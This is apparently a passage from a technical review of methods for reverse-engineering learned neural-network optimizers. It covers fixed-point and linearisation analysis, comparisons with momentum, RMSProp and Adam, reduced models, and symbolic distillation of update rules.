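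The two negative results apply only to the immediate response to a gradient. Suppose an optimizer keeps its learning rate α constant but gradually raises its momentum β from 0.5 to 0.9. The slope stays at −α, but the total effect of a small gradient grows from about 2α to 10α. To detect such a schedule, the analyst can insert one tiny gradient at step k of a zero-gradient run, add up all the later changes in the parameter, and repeat this for different k.

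### Limits of the zero-gradient test

Optimizers rarely receive 200 zero gradients in a row during meta-training, least of all at the start of a run, when gradients tend to be large. An exception is a channel in the MNIST network whose ReLU never switches on. Its weights get gradients of exactly zero, but for that reason their learning rate doesn't matter. The score can therefore reward a good schedule only on the nearby paths that real gradients produce, never directly on the zero-gradient path. Strong gradients may also push the state so far from the zero-gradient path that the schedule there no longer matters.

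The analyst can check how well the zero-gradient result applies to real training by recording a parameter's gradients during a real run and replaying them at 0%, 10%, 30% and 100% of their size. The 0% replay is the zero-gradient test, and the 100% replay reproduces the recorded run. If the effective learning rate follows much the same curve at every scale, the autonomous dynamics dominate. If the curve already changes shape at 10%, the zero-gradient result is a poor guide to real training.

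On MNIST, the zero-gradient path cannot fully explain the optimizer's behavior. The path ends at one point on the curve of fixed points, but parameters in real runs settle at different points, which have different effective learning rates.

A schedule stored in a fading state also has a built-in length. In the three-number example, 13% of the slow mode remains after 200 steps and 0.004% after 1,000. From then on, the state hardly changes and the learning rate stays at 0.1, however many steps remain. But a cosine schedule can be set to reach zero at the end of a run of any length. Meta-training on 200-step runs also never tests what happens later, when the optimizer might diverge. Longer meta-training runs reduce this problem but do not remove it. Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* that meta-training usually starts every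 run afresh, which favours the early steps and leaves the later ones under-trained.

### Optimizers that receive the step count

Many other learned optimizers receive the time as an input. Metz and colleagues included it in their 2019 study of meta-training so that the optimizer could imitate learning-rate schedules. The small network in *Practical tradeoffs between memory, compute, and performance in learned optimizers* (2022) has eleven time inputs, tanh(t/x), where t is the step number and x ranges from 1 to 100,000. Inputs with a small x level off early and those with a large x keep rising for longer, so together they indicate how many steps have passed. *PyLO* lists the same eleven inputs for one of its optimizers.

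The zero-gradient test does not suit this design. The network rescales its inputs other than the step count t across each block of parameters, so multiplying all the gradients in a block by ten leaves the inputs almost unchanged, and a slope at zero gradient has little meaning. The analyst can instead record the inputs at some step of a real run, change only t, and compare the sizes of the updates. Small changes in t are safest because large ones create combinations that never occur in a real run, such as gradient averages from step 10 with a step count of 2,000.

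A clock does not remove the dependence on the training horizon either. In runs of up to 2,000 steps, the input with x = 10,000 never exceeds 0.20, but by step 10,000 it reaches 0.76. The network then receives values outside its meta-training range.

Some optimizers receive the fraction of training completed, so their schedules can stretch or shrink to fit the length of the run. In *VeLO*, Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) describe a general-purpose learned optimizer with this input, meta-trained using about 4,000 TPU-months. They trained two image classifiers with target lengths between 1,000 and 10,000 steps, and each time the loss dropped sharply just before the chosen end. The drop moved with the target length, which is good evidence that the optimizer uses this input. They also recorded the step sizes in three ordinary runs and found a rapid rise followed by a gradual decline. These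 recordings alone are weaker evidence of a schedule, because changing gradients can also change the step size.

The schedule is easier to isolate in *Celo* (Moudgil, Knyazev and colleagues, 2025). A separate LSTM receives the training progress and the loss, and outputs one number that multiplies every update, so the analyst can plot that number. It adapted to the target length and differed between tasks, typically with a warm-up followed by repeated rises and cosine-like declines. The researchers also tested the optimizer without the scheduler on 17 tasks. They scored each run by dividing the final loss of the best Adam run by that of the learned optimizer, and averaged the middle half of the scores. Removing the scheduler lowered this average from 1.20 to 0.99. However, the scheduler also sets the overall step size for each task, so part of the drop may be unrelated to timing. Replacing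 its output with a tuned constant for each task would separate the effects of step size and timing.

*Celo2* replaces the learned schedule with a warm-up and cosine decay that the user sets by hand, and its update network has no time inputs. The paper attributes Celo's failure on large tasks to the learned scheduler. But in Moudgil and colleagues' experiments, the complete Celo was unstable on larger benchmark tasks, while a learned scheduler combined with Adam's update rule could train them. This suggests that the learned update rule is the weaker part.

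### Testing whether real runs use the schedule

A first check for the 2021 optimizers is to compute each parameter's effective learning rate along real runs and compare it with the zero-gradient curve at the same steps. Maheswaranathan and colleagues did part of this for MNIST by averaging the states within each layer, separately for weights and biases, and computing the rate along each average path. Biases had much lower rates than weights, and later layers had higher rates than earlier ones. The parameters therefore do not all follow one schedule, although their rates might share the same rise and fall.

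Even a close match would not prove that the autonomous dynamics cause the change, because gradients usually shrink during a run and could produce a similar curve. A better test is to start real runs from a later state on the zero-gradient path, such as h(100) instead of h(0). If the autonomous dynamics set the schedule, the warm-up should disappear and the rate should start near its usual value for step 100. If gradients set the rate, the curve should soon return to its usual shape.

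To test whether the schedule helps, the analyst can cancel it without changing the optimizer's state equations, by dividing each update by the zero-gradient learning rate for that step and multiplying by a constant. The constant needs tuning on separate problems, because otherwise the effect of a poor overall step size could be mistaken for the effect of removing the schedule. If the average loss on new test problems is then clearly higher than with the unmodified optimizer, the schedule contributes to the optimizer's performance.

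## Holding the gradient at non-zero values

Most gradients in training are not zero, and a series of large ones can move the optimizer's state far from its zero-gradient fixed point. To find where the state ends up, the analyst holds the gradient at a constant value g* and searches for a state h that satisfies F(h, g*) = h, called an input-dependent fixed point. Plotting the update function at this point shows how the optimizer responds to a new gradient after a long series of gradients equal to g*.

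### A network with a fixed point for each input

Sussillo and Barak used input-dependent fixed points to explain how a network of 200 units produces sine waves. The network received one of 51 constant inputs, each specifying a different frequency. The frequencies rose in equal steps from 0.1 to 0.6 radians per unit of time, so the slowest cycle took about 63 units of time and the fastest about 10.

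The researchers held the input at each of its 51 values and minimised q from states on the corresponding oscillation. Each time, they found a fixed point in the middle of the oscillation that did not exist without the input. It had 198 stable dimensions and two unstable ones, in which the state spirals outwards. The two unstable eigenvalues form a complex pair, whose imaginary part gives the speed of rotation. This speed closely matched the target frequency for every input.

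The agreement is surprising because the oscillations stay far from the fixed points. Sussillo and Barak therefore compared the linear and quadratic terms of the approximation along the oscillations. The linear term was at least twice as large as the quadratic term in all 51 cases. For the four slowest oscillations, the search also found a second fixed point outside the oscillation. Sussillo and Barak based their explanation on the central fixed point, which fitted the pattern of the other 47 inputs.

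In *On the Dynamics of Learning Time-Aware Behavior with RNNs*, DelMastro, Arora and colleagues (2023) studied 32-unit networks that, like optimizers, move in discrete steps. The networks received one of two symbols at each step, and the correct response to one of the symbols depended on the position in a hidden ten-step cycle. With the input held at either symbol, each network had a single fixed point, which was stable early in training. Later, the magnitude of the fixed point's largest eigenvalue rose past 1, and the state began to circle the point about once every ten steps. Across 15 training runs, this magnitude was on average close to 1 when accuracy on the time-dependent symbol passed 75%.

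A learned optimizer could behave the same way. If its state circled an unstable fixed point, its updates would rise and fall even when the gradient was constant. The analyst therefore has to check stability at every value of g*.

### The procedure

1. Record the gradients from ordinary runs and choose values of g* that cover their range, with both signs. Gradient sizes often span several powers of ten, so the values should be evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale.
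2. For each g*, search for fixed points as before, starting from recorded states and from the fixed point for the neighbouring value of g*.
3. Compute the Jacobian at each fixed point, with the gradient still at g*, and check that all eigenvalues have a magnitude below 1.
4. Plot the update function at the fixed point and record the effective learning rate.
5. Start from the zero-gradient fixed point, apply g* repeatedly, and count the steps until the state has covered 90% of the distance to the new fixed point.

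The last step shows whether the fixed point matters in practice. A running average with a decay of 0.9 covers 90% of the distance to its fixed point in 22 steps, but with a decay of 0.999 it needs about 2,300. In a 200-step run, the slower average never gets close to its fixed point.

### Where familiar optimizers come to rest

When the gradient is held at g*, momentum's fixed point satisfies h = βh + g*, so h = g*/(1 − β). The fixed points for different gradients form a straight line. The effective learning rate is α at all of them, because the stored sum h shifts the update function up or down without changing its slope.

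For any linear optimizer, the fixed points lie on a straight line as the constant gradient g* varies. If the linear approximation has Jacobian J and input vector b, the fixed point at g* is displaced by (I − J)⁻¹b g* from the fixed point at zero gradient. The linear approximation of a learned optimizer fails where its fixed points bend away from this line.

For RMSProp, v = β₂v + (1 − β₂)g*² gives v = g*². Since squaring removes the sign, g* and −g* lead to the same v. The update function there is

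Δx(g) = −αg / √(β₂g*² + (1 − β₂)g²)

At g = 0, the slope of the update with respect to g has magnitude α/(√β₂ |g*|), so multiplying g* by 100 divides the effective learning rate by 100. If the gradient stays at g*, the update has magnitude exactly α for any non-zero g*.

When the gradient is held at g*, Adam's two averages settle at m = g* and v = g*², so its fixed points trace a parabola in the plane of m and v. The effective learning rate at each fixed point is (1 − β₁)α/(√β₂ |g*|). The curve of the update against the new gradient also shifts vertically, because m contributes to the update even when the new gradient is zero. At the default settings, the size of this shift is about 0.9α for every non-zero g*, while momentum's shift grows in proportion to g*.

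The table uses α = 0.001 for all three and omits Adam's correction for early steps.

| Optimizer | Fixed points | Effective learning rate at g* = 0.1 | at g* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum, β = 0.9 | a straight line | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| RMSProp, β₂ = 0.9 | a half-line, shared by both signs | 0.0105 | 0.000105 |
| Adam, β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999 | a parabola | 0.0010 | 0.000010 |

### The S-shaped curve

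Maheswaranathan and colleagues swept g* over the range of gradients that each optimizer encountered. For linear regression, the Rosenbrock function and two moons, they found a single fixed point for each value, always an attractor. These points formed an S-shaped curve. The zero-gradient fixed point lay in the middle section, and large positive and large negative gradients led to opposite ends.

The update function became flatter towards both ends, and the two arms were symmetric. A series of large gradients therefore lowers the effective learning rate, which recovers as the gradients shrink and the state returns to the middle. The researchers point out that this takes several large gradients in a row, unlike clipping, which limits the response to a single large gradient.

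The lowest learning rates on the curve seemed to match the best learning rate for momentum on the same task. One hypothesis, from the appendix to the 2021 study, is that momentum must always use a low learning rate to avoid diverging on an occasional large gradient, while the learned optimizer can use a low rate only when needed. This may partly explain why the learned optimizer performs better.

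The hypothesis is plausible for the Rosenbrock function, whose steepest regions also have high curvature. At the corner (2, −1) of the area where runs start, the gradient is (4002, −1000) and the largest curvature is about 5,330. Gradient descent on a quadratic with that curvature diverges at learning rates above 2/5,330, or about 0.0004. At the minimum, the largest curvature is about 1,000 and the limit is about 0.002. Momentum raises both limits by the same factor, 1 + β. A fixed learning rate low enough to avoid divergence at the corner is therefore about five times lower than it needs to be near the minimum.

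Linear regression needs a different argument because each problem has constant curvature, so the size of the gradient does not affect whether momentum diverges. But the matrix A varies between problems, and a larger A tends to increase both the gradients and the curvature. Large gradients can therefore indicate that a problem needs a lower learning rate, while momentum has to use the same rate for every problem.

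### How new the mechanism is

*Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms* compares the effect to AdaGrad and RMSProp but describes the implementation as new. AdaGrad divides each gradient by the square root of the sum of all past squared gradients. Adam is a closer match in one respect, because its fixed points also have two arms, one for each sign, with a falling slope along both.

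An optimizer with a single unit can achieve the same effect without storing squared gradients. Let h become tanh(0.9h + g) at each step, and let the parameter change by −α times the new h. Near zero this is momentum with β = 0.9. For a frozen state h, the effective learning rate is α(1 − tanh²(0.9h)).

| Constant gradient g* | State h at rest | Effective learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | α |
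| ±0.1 | ±0.50 | 0.82α |
| ±1 | ±0.95 | 0.52α |
| ±10 | ±1.00 | 0.49α |

The state's sign sets the direction in which momentum pushes the parameter, and the learning rate falls as the state moves away from zero. The same number has both effects because tanh flattens at both ends, so a unit that old gradients have pushed towards 1 or −1 responds less to a new gradient. Adam uses two separate variables, m for momentum and v for scaling the learning rate.

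The learning rate in the one-unit network also stays between 0.49α and α, whereas RMSProp's has no such limits if ε is negligible. The learned optimizers resemble the one-unit network in this respect. The appendix plots the Rosenbrock optimizer's learning rates for gradient sizes from about 0.001 to 1,000, and the learning-rate axis ends at about 0.002. If the rate fell in proportion to 1/|g*|, as in RMSProp, a rate of 0.002 at a gradient size of 0.001 would become 0.000000002 at 1,000, which is far too low to match a useful learning rate for momentum.

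The learned optimizers adapt differently from RMSProp, but meta-training may have contributed little to the difference. A GRU's candidate state passes through tanh, so the architecture itself may produce some of the flattening. To find out how much, the analyst can run the same sweep on untrained GRUs with random weights. If their slopes also fall towards both ends of the sweep, meta-training has mainly adjusted the range of gradients over which this happens. The 2021 study does not report this comparison.

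### A stored learning rate on MNIST

The MNIST optimizer adapts its learning rate differently. Its fixed points form a line even at zero gradient, and the effective learning rate varies along that line (the appendix plots it on a colour scale from 0 to 5). Each parameter can therefore keep its own learning rate after the gradients have faded. On the other three tasks, every parameter returns to the same rate.

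AdaGrad has this property too. Its sum of squared gradients does not change when the gradient is zero, so every value of the sum is a fixed point, each with a different effective learning rate. Under a constant non-zero gradient the sum grows forever, so AdaGrad has no fixed point. In short runs, RMSProp with β₂ = 0.999 behaves almost like AdaGrad under zero gradients. After 200 zero gradients, v has fallen by 18% and the effective learning rate has risen by about 10%.

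A line of stored learning rates is therefore not new, but the learned version may be more flexible than AdaGrad. Its state might move along the line in both directions, while AdaGrad's learning rate can only fall. An analyst can check this by starting from different points on the line, applying a short series of gradients, setting the gradient back to zero, and recording where the state settles.

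### Weights, biases and layers

The researchers suspect that the line also explains why weights, biases and layers follow separate average paths on MNIST, including why biases have lower learning rates. All parameters share the same starting state and transition map, so any difference between their states must come from their gradients.

At the start of training, biases had much larger gradients on average than the weights in the later layers. If large gradients move the state towards lower learning rates, that would explain the lower rates for biases. But the researchers stress that their findings are correlative, not causal. Some other property of the gradients, such as how noisy they are or how often they change sign, may vary with layer and parameter type and be the cause.

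Replaying recorded gradients could separate these explanations. The analyst scales a weight's gradient sequence so that its average size matches that of a bias, then feeds it to the optimizer. If the state then follows a bias's typical path, gradient size explains most of the difference. Randomly flipping the signs of the gradients preserves their sizes but removes any lasting direction. Shuffling their order preserves the average but removes gradual changes over the run.

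An intervention on a newer optimizer gives more direct evidence that differences between parameter groups and over time can matter. In *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History*, Choi, Maulana and Jung (2026) divided the target model's parameters into groups of at most 256. For each group, their optimizer stores average gradients from separate periods, with longer periods further in the past. A small network sets the weight of each average and the overall scale of the update. The weights differed between groups and changed during training.

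The researchers then replaced the learned weights with equal ones partway through training an image classifier, while keeping the learned scale. Switching after update 5 raised the area under the training-loss curve over 200 updates by 16.4%, and switching after update 15 raised it by 17.0%. When they also fixed the scale at 1, the increases were 37.0% and 71.5%. On a larger vision transformer, with the scale fixed at 1 in both versions, all three runs with learned weights finished and all three with equal weights diverged.

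These experiments show that the learned weights affect training, but equal weights are a poor substitute because they give an average of many old gradients as much influence as the latest gradient. They also remove both the differences between groups and the changes over time. One could remove only the differences between groups by giving every group the average of all groups' weights at each step. The result would still not settle the MNIST question, because Choi and colleagues' network also receives each group's size and statistics of its parameter values, which could help it distinguish biases from weights.

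### Gradients that change over time

A constant gradient is large, always has the same sign and has no noise. If it lowers the learning rate, the analyst cannot tell which of these properties is responsible. Other simple gradient sequences can separate their effects.

Alternating the gradient between +a and −a keeps its size constant but removes its consistent direction. Real gradients alternate this way when a parameter repeatedly jumps across a minimum. The optimizer's state then has no fixed point, but the analyst can find the two states it alternates between by minimising ½|F(F(h, a), −a) − h|². The table compares the results for a = 1, with the same settings as before.

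| | Constant gradient of 1 | Alternating +1 and −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Momentum: size of the stored sum | 10 | 0.53 |
| RMSProp: effective learning rate | 0.00105 | 0.00105 |
| Adam: size of the update | α | 0.053α |
| One-unit network: effective learning rate | 0.52α | 0.82α |

RMSProp's learning rate depends only on the size of the gradients. In the one-unit network, alternating gradients mostly cancel before they can lower the learning rate, so the rate ends up the same as under a constant gradient of 0.1. Both optimizers would pass the constant-gradient test for adaptation, but near a steep minimum RMSProp would take smaller steps, relative to its usual ones, than the network would. The S-curve does not show which of the two the learned optimizers resemble more.

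A single pulse shows how an optimizer responds to one outlier, as distinct from a series of large gradients. If RMSProp has settled at a gradient of 0.1 and then receives a single gradient of 10, its effective learning rate drops from 0.0105 to 0.00033. The pulse's contribution to v then takes about 66 steps to shrink to the value v had before the pulse, or about 153 steps after a pulse of 1,000. In the one-unit network, pulses of 10 and 1,000 have almost the same effect, and if zero gradients follow, the learning rate returns to above 90% of its usual value within five steps.

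The pulse also affects the parameter directly. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues calculated in *The Hidden Ratio in Adam* (2026) that m²/v approaches (1 − β₁)²/(1 − β₂) for a very large pulse. With Adam's default decays this ratio is 10, so the update reaches about 3.16α. With both decays at 0.9 the ratio is 0.1, and the update is about 0.32α. The response to an outlier therefore differs tenfold between the two settings, although the update under a constant gradient is α in both.

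Adding noise to the gradient lets the analyst vary its mean and its spread separately. The analyst draws gradients with mean μ and standard deviation σ, runs the optimizer until its behaviour is steady, and averages the effective learning rate over many steps. Varying μ and σ while keeping μ² + σ² constant is useful because the average of RMSProp's v then stays the same. If a learned optimizer's effective learning rate changes under these conditions, that rate depends on more than the average squared gradient.

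Adam's update does depend on how μ² + σ² divides between mean and spread. Orvieto and Gower (2025), in *In Search of Adam's Secret Sauce*, showed that with β₁ = β₂ and a negligible ε, the size of its update is

α / √(1 + s²/m²)

where s² is a running estimate of the gradient's variance. With long averages, μ = 1 and σ = 0 give an update of α, while μ = 0.6 and σ = 0.8 give about 0.6α. Orvieto and Gower also proved that this kind of variance formula holds only if the two decays are equal.

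Maheswaranathan and colleagues report only zero and constant gradients for learned optimizers. Sussillo and Barak varied the size of a pulse, but only in their flip-flop network, and they left extending their method to continually changing inputs for future work.

### Why a constant gradient is a poor model of minibatch training

A constant non-zero gradient implies a loss that slopes downwards forever. Real gradients change as the parameter moves, and in minibatch training they also change because each step uses different data. The MNIST optimizer received gradients from batches of 100 images. Gradients on the three tasks with an S-curve had no minibatch noise, so the constant-gradient test suits those tasks better.

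With noisy gradients, the fixed point for the average gradient can be far from the typical state. If RMSProp receives gradients with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the fixed point for the mean gradient is v = 0, but v averages 1. Smoothing the gradients does not always recover the mean. If they have mean 0.1 and standard deviation 1, a running average with a decay of 0.9 has a standard deviation of about 0.23 and the wrong sign about a third of the time.

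Zhou and colleagues provide evidence that noise dominates in language-model training. They set both of Adam's decays to the same value β and studied the ratio

y = ((1 − β)/β) × (v − m²)/m²

Under a constant gradient, v settles at m² and y is zero. A derivation for pure noise with a mean of zero shows that y approximately follows the distribution of 2/Z², where Z is a standard normal variable. When y was measured during pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on models with 160 million to about 1 billion parameters, its distribution in each case stayed close to the pure-noise one over a broad range and changed little between early and late training.

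At β = 0.9, Adam's average update is about 0.18α under the pure-noise distribution and α under a constant gradient. Studying Adam only under constant gradients would therefore overstate its typical step more than fivefold. The measurements come from Adam on language models, so the factor may differ for a learned optimizer on MNIST. The analyst can compare that optimizer's states and learning rates in the constant-gradient sweep with those it produces on recorded minibatch gradients, replayed first in their original order and then with random signs.

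## Checking that the simplified account reproduces the optimizer

The fixed points, modes and update curves of a learned optimizer may suggest an explanation, for example that the network performs momentum with clipping. This is still a hypothesis, because any smooth network has a Jacobian at each of its fixed points, and the minimiser can find fixed points that don't influence real runs. To test the explanation, the analyst builds a reduced system, a simpler set of equations that contains only the proposed mechanisms, and checks whether it predicts the full optimizer's behaviour.

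### Four tests of increasing strength

The weakest test checks predictions one step ahead. The analyst takes each recorded state and gradient from a real run, computes the next state with the reduced system, and compares it with the true one. Smith and colleagues divide the length of the difference by the length of the true state. This relative error can be small even when the reduced system predicts poorly. If the state shrinks by 1% per step, predicting no change gives an error of about 1%, so the analyst should report the error of that trivial prediction too. The analyst should also compare the predicted parameter changes with the true ones, because an error in the state matters more if it lies along the readout.

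Matching the optimizer is much harder when the reduced system runs by itself, with each prediction starting from the previous one. Suppose a mode has an eigenvalue of 0.99 and the reduced system uses 0.98. From a starting value of 1, the error after one step is about 1%. After 50 steps, the true value is 0.61 and the predicted value is 0.36. Over a long run, the reduced system gives each gradient only half its true total effect.

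An analyst can check a reduced optimizer against the original in two ways. The first is to replay gradients recorded from the original, which isolates errors in the update rule. The second is to let the reduced optimizer train the target problem itself, so that its gradients depend on its own updates. In the second case, the final loss is a poor measure of agreement. On the loss x²/2, for example, gradient descent starting from x = 1 brings x within a millionth of the minimum in 20 steps with a learning rate of either 0.5 or 0.6, even though the higher rate takes steps 20% larger from the same point. Comparing the parameters step by step reveals the difference.

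The 2021 study ran a reduced system for one optimizer, the linear-regression network that matched tuned momentum. This system kept only the network's leading mode and behaved almost exactly like the full network, although the *Appendix for Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms* gives no error figure. This is the clearest success of the fixed-point method on a learned optimizer, but it is also the easiest case, because a linear approximation already described the network very well.

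A reduced system can predict ordinary runs and still be wrong about the cause, because if two quantities always rise and fall together, a model built on either one will fit. The analyst can separate them by disturbing a mode. In the worked example with a slow eigenvalue of 0.9 and a w·r of −0.01, adding one unit of the slow mode to the state should change the next updates by −0.009, −0.0081 and so on, or −0.09 in total, if the gradients stay as recorded. The analyst can also subtract the mode's component from the state at every step. If the optimizer still builds up speed under a steady gradient, other modes must be supplying momentum. As a control, the analyst can remove a random direction of the same size. Sussillo and Barak similarly disturbed the flip-flop network with pulses of different sizes, which pushed it towards its saddle.

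An explanation that passes all these tests may still apply to only one network. Repeating the analysis with other random seeds and architectures shows whether other networks trained on the same task learn the same mechanism.

### Replacing a network with many linear systems

Sussillo and Barak gave error figures for a linear replacement of their moving-average network. The network has 100 units and receives one-second pulses with random values between −1 and 1, separated by 5 to 30 seconds. A second input signals when a pulse is present. Before each new pulse, the network has to output the average of the last two, so it stores both values. When a pulse arrives, the network has to replace the older value with the latest one and store the new pulse as the latest.

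The network keeps both values on its sheet of slow points. Each slow point has two modes that barely fade, one for each direction along the sheet, and 98 that fade quickly. Sussillo and Barak collected 2,000 slow points with a q just below 10⁻¹⁰. A stricter tolerance would have made each linear approximation better but left parts of the sheet uncovered. The replacement then repeated four steps:

1. Find the slow point nearest to the current state.
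2. Compute the displacement of the state from it.
3. Multiply the displacement by the Jacobian at that slow point and add the slow point's own small drift, which gives the velocity.
4. Move the state for a short time at that velocity.

The researchers started the full network and its linear replacement from the same states, ran both for 20 seconds, and decoded the two stored values from each. The mean squared difference between the two systems was 0.0067 for the new pulse and 0.074 for the value that had to move from latest to older, which correspond to typical errors of about 0.08 and 0.27 for pulses that range from −1 to 1. The linear systems reproduced the storage of a new pulse well but the transfer of the old one only roughly. The full network's mean squared error on the task was about 10⁻⁷.

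Sussillo and Barak used the full network during the one-second pulse of strong input and started the comparison from the state it had reached. A learned optimizer receives a gradient at every step, so its reduced system would have to handle the input too. The replacement's 2,000 Jacobians, each 100 by 100, hold 20 million numbers, compared with the network's 10,000 recurrent weights, so the replacement tests whether the dynamics are locally linear but does not simplify them.

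Sussillo and Barak also checked that their method did not depend on finely tuned weights. They added random noise to the recurrent weights at levels from 10⁻⁷ to 0.1, and tested 50 noisy networks per level on 1,000 examples each. At a noise level of 0.006, the output drifted but its average squared error stayed below 0.01. In an example network at this level, the sheet was still in roughly the same place, although every slow point had a higher q and one fixed point had moved off the sheet.

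For an optimizer, weight noise could provide a sharper test. A small change δJ in the Jacobian shifts the eigenvalue of a mode by about l·(δJ r), where l and r are the mode's left and right eigenvectors. The analyst can use this shift to predict how much longer or shorter momentum should last in each noisy copy, then check the prediction by measurement. If an eigenvalue falls from 0.99 to 0.985, for example, the total effect of a gradient on that mode should fall by a third.

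### Training the linear approximation with the network

A switching linear dynamical system is a set of linear rules and a procedure for choosing which one applies at each step. A simple procedure is to use the rule for the nearest slow point, but that rule need not give the best approximation, and errors add up over a run. When Smith and colleagues linearised ordinary trained networks in this way, the predicted paths diverged from the true ones after many steps, so they could score only one-step predictions.

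Their Jacobian switching linear dynamical system learns the choice. A second small network E, with two layers, receives the current state a of the linear system and outputs a point e to linearise around. The linear system then moves to

a(k) = e + J(e)(a(k−1) − e) + B(e)(u(k) − u*)

Here u is the input, u* is a reference input (usually zero), and J and B are the derivatives of the original network with respect to its state and input. J and B come from the recurrent network's weights, so the linear system's dynamics don't have to be learned separately.

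Smith and colleagues trained both networks together on a loss with four terms. Two measured how well the recurrent network and the linear system performed the task. The third penalised any e that was not a fixed point of the recurrent network, and the fourth penalised differences between the states of the two systems. On a version of the three-bit memory task, the fixed-point penalty had a weight of 100, the state penalty 10, and the task terms 3 and 1. After training, the linear system could run whole trials by itself with much less error than the standard method had on single steps.

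Co-training improved the accuracy but also changed how the network solved the memory task. An ordinary GRU used the familiar eight attractors with saddles between them. In the co-trained GRU, the points between the memories had eigenvalues close to 1, like the memories themselves, instead of being saddles. Starting co-training from the weights of an ordinary trained GRU converted the old solution into the new one. On another task, in which a network had to add up one of two noisy signals and ignore the other, co-training made the linear approximation more accurate while leaving the solution much the same.

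Co-training would therefore produce a new learned optimizer that is easier to explain but might perform worse. It would not necessarily explain an existing optimizer. To explain one, the analyst could freeze its weights and train only E. Because B can differ from one expansion point to the next, a switching system can represent an effective learning rate that changes with the state, which a single linear approximation cannot. However, Smith and colleagues made E depend only on the state. Gradients move an optimizer's fixed points along the S-curve, so E would probably need the gradient as an input too. Smith and colleagues suggest this variant but did not test it.

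### Curved reduced models

In *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025), Marraffa, Krause and colleagues object to both slow points and linear approximations. Whether a state counts as a slow point depends on a threshold the analyst chooses. A linear approximation at an ordinary fixed point is valid only in a region that contains no other isolated fixed point, so it cannot describe a switch from one fixed point to another.

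Spectral submanifolds are an alternative to linearising around a fixed point. In a linear system, the slowest modes span a line or plane, and a state that starts on it stays on it. A nonlinear system usually has a curved version, which is tangent at the fixed point to the line or plane given by the linear approximation and extends far beyond the region where that approximation holds. Other states approach this curved surface as their fast modes fade, so the motion on the surface describes the long-run behaviour. The SSMLearn algorithm uses simulated runs of the network to fit the shape of the surface and a polynomial equation for the motion on it.

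Marraffa and colleagues applied this to three networks from earlier studies. One, with 100 units, decides whether a chosen signal is positive or negative. With the input held constant, a single variable and a fifth-order polynomial reproduced its paths with an average normalised error of about 0.03. The curve contains two stable fixed points, one for each decision, with an unstable one between them. Changing the input moves the unstable point, which changes which starting states lead to which decision. For one weak input, the input's direction along the curve would by itself have predicted the wrong decision, but the network reached the right one because its state started on the correct side of the unstable point.

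The second network, also with 100 units, produces sine waves, and two variables were enough to describe it. For a target frequency of 1.9 Hz, the reduced model oscillated at 1.92 Hz and the full network at 1.91 Hz, but the average error along the path was about 0.5. Two waves with slightly different frequencies drift out of step, so a reduced model can have nearly the right frequency but give the wrong state at a given moment. Whether the frequency error or the phase error matters depends on the model's purpose. In an optimizer, a phase error would push the parameter in the wrong direction at some steps.

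The third network has 256 units, as many as the GRUs in the 2021 study, and stores an angle. Earlier researchers had described its memory as a ring of slow points. In the two-variable model, the ring has only one stable and one unstable fixed point, joined by two paths along which the state drifts slowly towards the stable one. The memory therefore decays, but slowly enough for the task.

The curve of approximate fixed points in the MNIST optimizer may have a similar structure. To use the method on it, the analyst would need to find at least one fixed point and hold the gradient constant. The method is harder to apply when the gradient changes at every step. The theory now covers some changing inputs and small bounded noise, but the noise in minibatch gradients is often not small compared with the average gradient.

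### What networks trained on the same task share

Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues ran the largest test of whether results repeat across networks in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019). They combined four architectures (a plain recurrent network, the GRU, the LSTM and a simpler gated network) with two activation functions, three sizes and four strengths of regularisation. They trained each of the 96 combinations from 30 random seeds, which gave 2,880 networks per task. The tasks were three-bit memory, generating sine waves, and summing one of two noisy signals over time.

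The researchers first compared the geometry of the networks' states by looking for linear transformations that align one network's states with another's. Networks clustered by architecture and activation function. In some cases an untrained network resembled a trained one more closely than two trained networks with different activation functions resembled each other. Similar-looking paths in a plot of principal components are therefore weak evidence that two networks work the same way.

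They then compared the arrangement of fixed points. For the memory task, they started each network slightly away from each of its fixed points, 100 times per point, and recorded where it went. This produced a graph with fixed points as nodes and the probabilities of moving between them as links. These graphs were very similar across architectures. However, the comparison requires every network to have the same number of fixed points, so they discarded the networks with an unusual number, fewer than 10% of the total, which slightly overstates the agreement.

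The number of important modes varied more. When the task was to add up a signal, plain networks used one mode with an eigenvalue of 1, while gated networks spread the sum over many modes with eigenvalues near 1. Maheswaranathan and colleagues showed this by setting the eigenvalues of the linear approximation to zero one at a time, starting with the smallest, and recomputing the response to one unit of input.

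A GRU may spread a single computation over several modes for reasons unrelated to the task, which matters for the claim that the MNIST optimizer uses several momentum timescales. But the other three optimizers in the 2021 study were also GRUs and needed only one or two modes, so the architecture cannot be the whole explanation. Training several MNIST optimizers with GRUs and plain recurrent networks would show how much of the spread comes from the gates. There is also less reason to expect agreement between optimizers than between networks trained on the memory task, because that task specifies the correct output at every step, while many different update rules can achieve a low average loss.

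### Fitting a formula to a learned optimizer

An algebraic formula would be the most convenient reduced system. In *Symbolic Learning to Optimize*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2022) obtained such formulas by symbolic distillation. They meta-trained LSTM optimizers in the usual way, then ran each one on target problems and recorded 5,000 samples, each pairing the inputs from the latest 20 steps with the resulting update. They then searched for a formula that computes the update from those inputs.

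The search used genetic programming, which randomly replaced, added or deleted operations and constants in a population of 200 formulas and favoured those that fitted the data well. The available operations included arithmetic, powers, exponentials and functions that flatten for large inputs, such as tanh. A complexity score counted the operations and inputs in each formula, so the researchers could choose between simple and elaborate candidates. The search took about five hours on an ordinary processor.

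A window of 20 steps limits what a formula can represent. Under momentum, the share of a gradient's total effect that comes after the first 20 steps is 12% with β = 0.9 and 82% with β = 0.99. A formula that receives only the raw gradients in the window therefore cannot capture a slow mode, unless the search can use other inputs that carry the older information.

One formula came from an LSTM that received raw gradients, in the 2016 design of Andrychowicz and colleagues, trained on small digit classifiers:

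Δx = 0.013 e^(−0.835 asinh(t)) × (erfc(sinh(g) + Σ cᵢ tanh(gᵢ)) − 1)

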